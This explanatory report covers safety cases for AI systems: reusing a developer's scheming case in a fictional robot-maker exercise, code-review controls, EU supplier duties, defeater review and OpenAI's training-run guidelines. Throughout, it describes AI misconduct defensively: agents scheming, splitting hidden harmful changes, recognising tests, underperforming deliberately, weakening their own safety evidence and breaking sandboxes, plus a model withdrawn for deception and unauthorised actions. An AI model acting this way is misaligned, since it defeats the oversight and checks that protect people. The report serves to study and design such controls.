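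| ISO 26262 | What the part does if the assumptions about the vehicle hold | The real vehicle satisfies every assumption, or an impact analysis deals with the difference |
| EN 50129 | The conditions under which the safety claim holds | The system meets each condition, or the operator has accepted it |

In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) propose extending this practice to AI. A manufacturer would use the modular structure described in the last section to build its safety case from its suppliers' cases, and would check that each component's guarantees meet the others' demands. Some assumptions concern conditions outside all the components. For example, an infrared detector finds a worker only if enough body heat gets through the worker's clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what people near the machine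 wear.

Adler and Klaes favour such arguments partly because integrity levels fit machine learning badly. The strictest level in IEC 61508 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, while common classifiers get between one input in 10 and one in 1,000 wrong. A supplier of such a classifier can't truthfully claim the strictest level, but it can state an error rate and the conditions under which it measured that rate.

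### The RobotCorp trial

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tries to use a published safety case for a language model as a component case. Its example is a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories. The company's chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software more quickly and cheaply.

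The trial tested a method for checking whether a decision-maker understands a safety case well enough to rely on it. Four people worked on it for 12 weeks, with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy. Some acted as the experts who write the safety argument, and others as the decision-maker accountable for the result. A team leader and the method's developer supported them.

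They started with a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. In it, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 can't cause severe harm by scheming when Google uses it internally. This would take both stealth (the ability to act without overseers noticing) and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use that knowledge), according to Google DeepMind, which tested for both and concluded that the model didn't have enough of them.

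RobotCorp couldn't reuse Google DeepMind's "inability" case because it assumes the oversight that Google has over its own staff and systems. Barrett and colleagues point out that a customer gets the model without that oversight. They argue that the case was really a control case, because it depended on controls around the model.

The two companies also meant different things by harm. Barrett and colleagues took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion in damage, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The probability that matters to RobotCorp is:

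P(loss above $10m) = P(loss above $1bn) + P(loss between $10m and $1bn)

Google DeepMind's claim concerns only the first term on the right. Even if that term were zero, a faulty batch of robots could still cause $50 million in damage.

The third problem was that the case had unresolved defeaters. Some came from Google DeepMind's own researchers, and others from an earlier review that Barrett led. For example, the model might recognise a test and behave differently, or it might become stealthier when a customer gave it more tools and memory. The human results used for comparison with the model were also noisy, and the comparison was reversed on two of five tasks.

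Treated as a contract, Google DeepMind's safety case has assumptions that are too strong for RobotCorp and guarantees that are too weak. Separately, the defeaters cast doubt on whether the claim holds even inside Google.

### Building a case around the supplied model

The team then limited use of the agent to RobotCorp's product developers and widened the system boundary to include the software development process and the robots' physical protections, so the argument could use controls that RobotCorp owned. The model stayed outside the boundary, as a component that RobotCorp relied on but didn't assure.

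The new top claim was that the agent had less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm included a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one other casualty, over the lifetime of the products containing the agent's code. The team divided this probability equally between harm with and without human malice, then divided the share without malice equally between mistakes and scheming. That left one in 40,000 for scheming, the only part they worked out in detail.

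They gave this whole allowance to harm from the robots' code, which leaves nothing for harm the agent might cause directly, such as diverting company money to buy computing power. They hadn't yet decided how to divide the allowance in the end, and they list the lack of a derivation for the one in 10,000 target as a defeater.

To keep harmful code out of the robots, the team proposed five controls:

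| Control | How it works | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traceability | The system blocks any change that doesn't match an approved requirement or request | The requirement itself may be wrong |
| Varied automatic checks | Several tools examine the code on a system the agent can't alter | The tools may miss the same faults |
| Analysis across changes | A tool searches the agent's whole history for harm that no single change reveals | RobotCorp has no established practice from which to set a target |
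| Independent review | Two people check safety-relevant changes, at first without seeing the agent's explanation | A well-hidden fault may get past both |
| Take-down | RobotCorp suspends an agent caught scheming and withdraws its code for rechecking | Harmful code may already be in products |

The analysis across changes deals with the same problem as the leak split between two e-mails. The team assumed that the agent could write code as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, read the entire review process, and spread an attack over any number of changes.

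If harmful code gets through, hard limits on the robot's movements and a separate safety monitor are supposed to prevent injury. RobotCorp couldn't simply multiply the failure rates of the code checks and the physical limits, because a scheming agent might choose a fault that the limits don't catch, such as a slow movement at the wrong moment.

The agent could also weaken the evidence in its own safety case. Tests it writes for its own code may miss the faults it introduced, and checking tools it helps to write may miss the same faults it does. The team therefore required independent confirmation of anything the agent wrote, and did not include tools it had worked on when counting different checks. A supplied model can compromise a company's assurance process in this way even if the supplier has described the model accurately.

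### A decision to invest

The team had no evidence that the new controls worked, and marked the evidence for each as still to be gathered. They also set no target for the share of harmful changes the checks had to catch. The argument showed what RobotCorp would need to prove before it could deploy the agent.

RobotCorp's decision therefore changed from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in the controls and gather the evidence for a later deployment decision. The company could abandon this work without endangering anyone. But Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the cost of the work with the expected gain in productivity, so RobotCorp lacked information it needed even for this smaller decision.

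This was a role-based exercise about an invented company, and the researchers were testing their own method. Another team might have judged some of the defeaters less serious. The mismatch in oversight is harder to dispute, because Google DeepMind made its claim about Google's internal use. The $1 billion figure is an interpretation, but the undefined term "severe harm" would have been a problem for RobotCorp anyway.

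The team also found a gap in their hazard analysis when they compared their argument with guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority on employees who misuse their access. They hadn't considered an agent that manipulates staff, or one that gives an outsider access to RobotCorp's systems. The integrator should analyse these hazards, because they depend on the people and systems around the agent.

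### What model developers could supply

Barrett and colleagues conclude that developers should provide component safety cases with their models. They make three requests, each of which would give the integrator information that suppliers of conventional safety parts already provide.

They first ask for safety application conditions. Developers could write many of these now, because they know which protections they relied on in their own arguments. For example, Google DeepMind could have stated that its claim holds only if independent reviewers examine every change before it enters a product. RobotCorp would then have known what it had to show. The conditions can't cover every use of a general-purpose model, but a developer can limit its claim to the uses it has analysed.

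They also call for developers to describe how the model can fail or be attacked, and to analyse its reliability. Today this is only partly possible, because developers can report the failures they have found but nobody can list all the failures of a large language model. The failure rate may also be much higher on the company's own mail than on the supplier's test messages. The supplier could instead give the company its tests and enough access to run them on the company's own system.

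The third request is for capability test results, each tied to an identified configuration, including the model version and the software used in the test. Integrators can use these results to decide how capable an adversary their controls must withstand. But a model may do more with better tools than it did in the test, and one that deliberately performs badly will appear less capable than it is. The results are therefore most useful as a minimum estimate of the model's capability. If the model hid a harmful change from expert reviewers in a test, RobotCorp should assume that it can do so in deployment, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't.

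System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, already supply some of this information. They typically describe capability tests, misbehaviour seen in testing and the model's resistance to attack, which helps with the second and third requests. They help much less with the first, because customers usually can't tell from them which protections they must reproduce for the test results to apply. Barrett and colleagues found that developers don't currently offer component safety cases that customers can build on.

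Component cases will be harder to write for more capable models. Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models, and they know of no component case that argues a model is safe in any setting because it is aligned. Customers therefore have to build their own control cases. This fits the dependability view, which relies little on trust in the model, but customers still need to know what their controls must withstand.

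### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act gives some integrators a legal right to information from suppliers. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI for listed purposes such as assessing creditworthiness, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. Integrators often count as "providers" under the Act, because a provider is broadly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.

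The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the AI Act. (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives its number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.) Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and a supplier of an AI model, tool or other component for it must make a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

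Another part of Article 25 applies when a company takes over responsibility for an existing AI system, for instance by changing its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one and, where relevant, supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties overlap considerably with what Barrett and colleagues ask of developers. However, the original provider can avoid them by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

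Companies that breach either duty can face fines, but neither duty applies yet. Both start on 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed high-risk purpose, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. A related duty under the Act, in force since August 2025, requires developers of new general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them.

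A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies that integrate AI from others to review their supplier agreements. Those agreements have a lot to settle:

| Subject | What Article 25 requires | What the agreement must settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Whatever the provider needs to comply | How detailed it is, and whether it includes failure rates and test records |
| Known weaknesses | Disclosure when another company takes over responsibility for a system | Whether the supplier also reports weaknesses it finds later |
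| Testing | Access where the provider needs it | Which version the integrator may test, how much, and who pays |
| Model updates | No specific notice period | How much warning the integrator gets, and how long it can keep the old version |
| Performance | No guaranteed level | Whether the supplier promises one, and under what conditions |

The Act bases the help a supplier must give on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If developers don't normally write component safety cases, an integrator will find it hard to argue that this standard entitles it to one. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Article 25 and could use them to state what a model supplier should disclose.

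Many integrators also fall outside these duties. The Omnibus moved machinery into the group of products, including cars, trains and aircraft, that the Act leaves mostly to their own safety laws. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules that apply by 2 August 2028, but it doesn't have to carry over Article 25. A robot maker like RobotCorp may therefore have no claim under that article. In any case, a coding agent that only helps to write software doesn't necessarily make the finished robot a high-risk AI system.

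The support agent in the records example probably isn't high-risk either, so the company has to negotiate for what it needs. It should also ask which model the filter's supplier uses, because two products from different suppliers may be built on the same model and miss the same leaks.

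## Reviewing the argument and knowing when it lapses

The company in the records example now has an argument with nine claims, written by people who want the agent to go into service. Before anyone relies on it, someone has to look for reasons it might be wrong. The company must also be able to tell when a change, such as a new language model from the supplier, has invalidated the argument.

### The Nimrod review

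On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet the customer accepted the work as finished. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

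This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Haddon-Cave recommended "risk cases" instead of safety cases, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed that idea and rejected it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. That describes a good safety case, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case were also supposed to be writing a good one. The reply therefore depends on having a review process that makes people look for evidence that the system is unsafe.

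### Three defeaters for the records argument

The method in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) includes a systematic search for defeaters. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system isn't safe. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes both as ways to reduce confirmation bias.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning that leads to the claim. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt, and the top claim has no support until the team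 has done this for all of them. If a defeater is correct and too serious to accept, the company has to stop and change the system.

Claim 6 in the records example is that the other supporting claims are together enough to keep leaks to one per million tasks. A reviewer might raise these three defeaters against it (the details are invented).

The undermining defeater is that the 6,000 planted leaks were too much alike. Suppose staff wrote 60 leaks and made 100 variations of each. If each set of variations counts as only one test, the company has 60 clean tests, which show only that the filter and the approver together miss fewer than one leak in 20. The calculated limit for this route would then rise from 0.5 to 50 leaks per million tasks. Comparing the planted leaks with the model's own would help, but the model didn't attempt a leak in any of its 3,000 test tasks. Testers can trick the model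 into attempting some and add them to the trial. These may still differ from accidental leaks, so the company could accept the remaining doubt for three months while a second person reads every reply.

The undercutting defeater concerns timing. The permission check runs when the agent opens an account, but the reply may then wait hours for the approver. Suppose a customer removes her former husband from her account while the reply is waiting, and the approver then releases a statement to him. The permission check worked and the model answered a proper request, but the statement still went to someone who no longer had a right to it. The company can answer this defeater by having the mail server check the recipient's rights again just before sending.

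The rebutting defeater is a leak in a trial of the whole system. Suppose the company runs 2,000 tasks and one reply goes to a letting agent whom the customer had copied into an earlier message. If the true leak rate were one in a million, the chance of any leak in 2,000 tasks would be about 0.2%. The company should stop, limit each reply to one recipient, and look for other claims that assumed there was only one recipient. Running another 2,000 tasks without a leak would help check the repair, but would only show that the leak rate is below about one in 670.

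A reviewer who reads the case a year later needs to know why the company accepted or dismissed each doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the rationale, the underlying assumptions and the severity. The card for the planted leaks might look like this, with the decision and a condition for reopening it added:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Rationale | The 6,000 planted leaks came from only 60 originals |
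| Underlying assumption | Leaks that testers provoke resemble accidental ones |
| Severity | Up to 50 leaks per million tasks by this route, against an allowance of 0.5 |
| Decision | Accept for three months, while a second person reads every reply |
| Reopen if | The model changes, or customers start sending a different kind of mail |

*Defeater Cards* also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters. A team could make its case look well tested by listing 40 doubts that each take a minute to dismiss, such as the possibility that someone forgot to switch the filter on. The number of refuted defeaters is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly the team looked for flaws.

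### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases about frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026).

The most detailed account is in Chinese, by 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026). Each safety case should cover three subjects:

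| Subject | Examples of what the case should cover |
| --- | --- |
| Alignment training | Finding and repairing tasks that reward cheating, and tracking whether the model recognises tests |
| Containment | Repeated attempts to break the sandbox, and tamper-proof records of what agents do |
| Monitoring | Detection of known kinds of misbehaviour, and deadlines for responding to urgent alerts |

Someone from another team then looks for gaps in the case, estimates the risk separately, and writes up both in a dissent. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run, whereas under a majority vote, two reviewers who wanted the run to continue could overrule a third who had found a serious flaw.

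If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert before its deadline, the run pauses automatically. This is a sensible default because it covers cases where the engineer is asleep or the pager is broken, but it doesn't cover cases where someone acknowledges the alert and then wrongly dismisses it. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run when a new finding, such as a security vulnerability, could invalidate the safety case. Such a finding is a defeater discovered after approval.

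In September, OpenAI said structured documentation "should be required" before a frontier run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework, though 卜 reports that it was already introducing the guidelines internally. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, but the rigour of aviation or nuclear power was still an aspiration. It also said its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, which does not commit the group to reviewing every decision.

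Outsiders can verify only some of this. They can see that OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled after tests found more deception and more unauthorised actions than in the previous model. They mostly have to rely on the company's account of pauses in training, such as the one in August, when OpenAI stopped workloads until they met stricter security requirements. A pause after an incident also isn't evidence that a dissent or a veto would have prevented the incident.

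The four outside assessors who signed agreements on 16 November may find out more. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR, another of the assessors, said OpenAI had redacted some findings from an earlier pilot, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026).

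A written dissent is useful only if managers act on it. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (2026) carries a New York Times report that two employees e-mailed executives months before the July attack on Hugging Face, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly, and the employees said nothing changed. OpenAI says it takes security concerns seriously. The new guidelines would require the training team to respond to such a warning from the assigned dissenter, but other employees would still depend on the ordinary channels.

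OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in 2026. It told the Wall Street Journal that they had broken rules on sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising concerns. The researchers dispute its account. Whoever is right, the next person who has to write a dissent will know about the dismissals and may hold back.

Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would give the board and technical staff vetoes too. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right to me as a general rule for safety cases, because blocked attempts are the earliest evidence that a claim about the model is wrong.

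### Replacing the model

Suppose the company switches its agent to a newer language model and leaves the filter, the approver and the permissions as they are. A claim loses its support if its evidence, its reasoning or its stated conditions depended on the old model:

| Claim | After the model changes |
| --- | --- |
| 2. The model can open only the sender's account | The analysis of the permission rules still holds, but testers should repeat their attempts to get round them |
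| 3. The model attempts a leak in at most one task in 1,000 | Falls, because the 3,000 tasks tested the old model |
| 4. The filter and the approver together miss at most one attempted leak in 2,000 | Falls, because the planted leaks were meant to resemble the old model's |
| 5. The monitor suspends the agent if it opens another account | Holds if the monitor reads the database log, but not if it relies on the model's written reasoning |
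| 6. The other claims are jointly sufficient | Falls until the company has new figures and has tried the whole system again |
| 7. The components share no unaddressed failure mode | The directory audit holds, but the filter may be built on the same model as the new agent |
| 8. The components' assumptions are compatible | Falls if the new model writes in a language the filter can't read |
| 9. No unlisted path leads to a leak | Needs another search, because a more capable model may find new uses for an existing connection |

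Claim 4 is the easiest to overlook, because neither component it describes has changed. The software in Zhao's framework would miss it too, because the filter's digital fingerprint would still match the one stored with the old result, so the company has to record the agent's model as one of the conditions of the filter's test.

A better model can also make the whole system less safe. Suppose the new one attempts a leak in only one task in 2,000, half the old limit, but paraphrases so well that the filter and the approver together miss one attempt in 100. The system then leaks five records per million tasks by this route, ten times the allowance. The company could find this out safely by giving the new model copies of incoming mail and withholding its replies, while the old model continues to answer customers.

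### Noticing changes that nobody announced

Some changes don't come with a new version number, such as when customers start asking about a new product or a supplier adjusts a model without telling anyone. Feakins and colleagues cite Kelly's 2008 complaint about safety case "shelf-ware", documents that nobody reads after approval.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, recommends safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds. For claim 3, the company could count the leaks the model attempts. At 1,000 tasks a day, a model exactly at its limit attempts about seven a week. If the company investigates whenever it counts 14 or more in a week, and the attempts are independent, it will have a false alarm about once every 80 weeks. If the model's rate triples, the company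 will notice within the first week about 96% of the time.

However, the company can count only the attempts that get caught. If the count drops from seven a week to one, the model may have improved, or the filter and the approver may have stopped recognising its leaks. The company therefore needs a separate indicator for claim 4, such as the share of leaks planted in ordinary mail that the filter and the approver catch.

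A dynamic safety case uses software to connect the argument to the current state of the system, so that a change to the system marks the affected claims for review. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) combines these automated checks with the indicators from UL 4600. When the company replaces its model, the checks can flag claim 3 before the new model answers any customers, whereas an indicator would need days of real mail. The checks can't flag a change that nobody has recorded, but an indicator may pick up its effects.

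The evidence for the automated approach is mostly demonstrations. Cârlan and colleagues applied their method to a template for arguing about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Zhao's chatbot was a proof of concept. These examples show that software can update parts of an argument, but they don't measure whether it finds outdated claims sooner than engineers would. Software can update a number and leave the reasoning around it unchanged, so people still have to review claim 6.

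### When AI systems help to write the argument

OpenAI's guidelines suggest using agents to find and repair flawed training tasks, and the company uses its strongest models to test its containment. Part of the evidence in a safety case about OpenAI's models can therefore come from the company's own models. In the RobotCorp exercise, the team handled this problem by requiring independent confirmation of anything the agent wrote.

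Barrett and colleagues are also concerned that people may approve such cases without understanding them, because an AI-generated document can look coherent even if nobody at the company understands it. They propose that the decision-maker state what they do and don't understand, and show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The company in the records example could ask its director which claims would no longer hold if the filter's supplier changed its model. A director who has only read a polished summary would probably miss the possibility of a shared failure. Barrett and colleagues have devised tests of this kind but haven't yet given them to anyone, so it isn't known how well they work.

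Language models can also help search for defeaters. *CoDefeater* (2024) examined this in two case studies, and Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops to find defeaters while writing *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). Letting a model suggest defeaters is safer than letting it dismiss them, because a bad suggestion wastes a reviewer's time, while a wrong dismissal can hide a real hazard. But reviewers could take a long list from a model as a sign that the search was thorough, and a model reviewing its own safety case could leave out the defeater that matters most. The company should have people search before they see the model's list, and should get that list from a model other than the one the agent uses.
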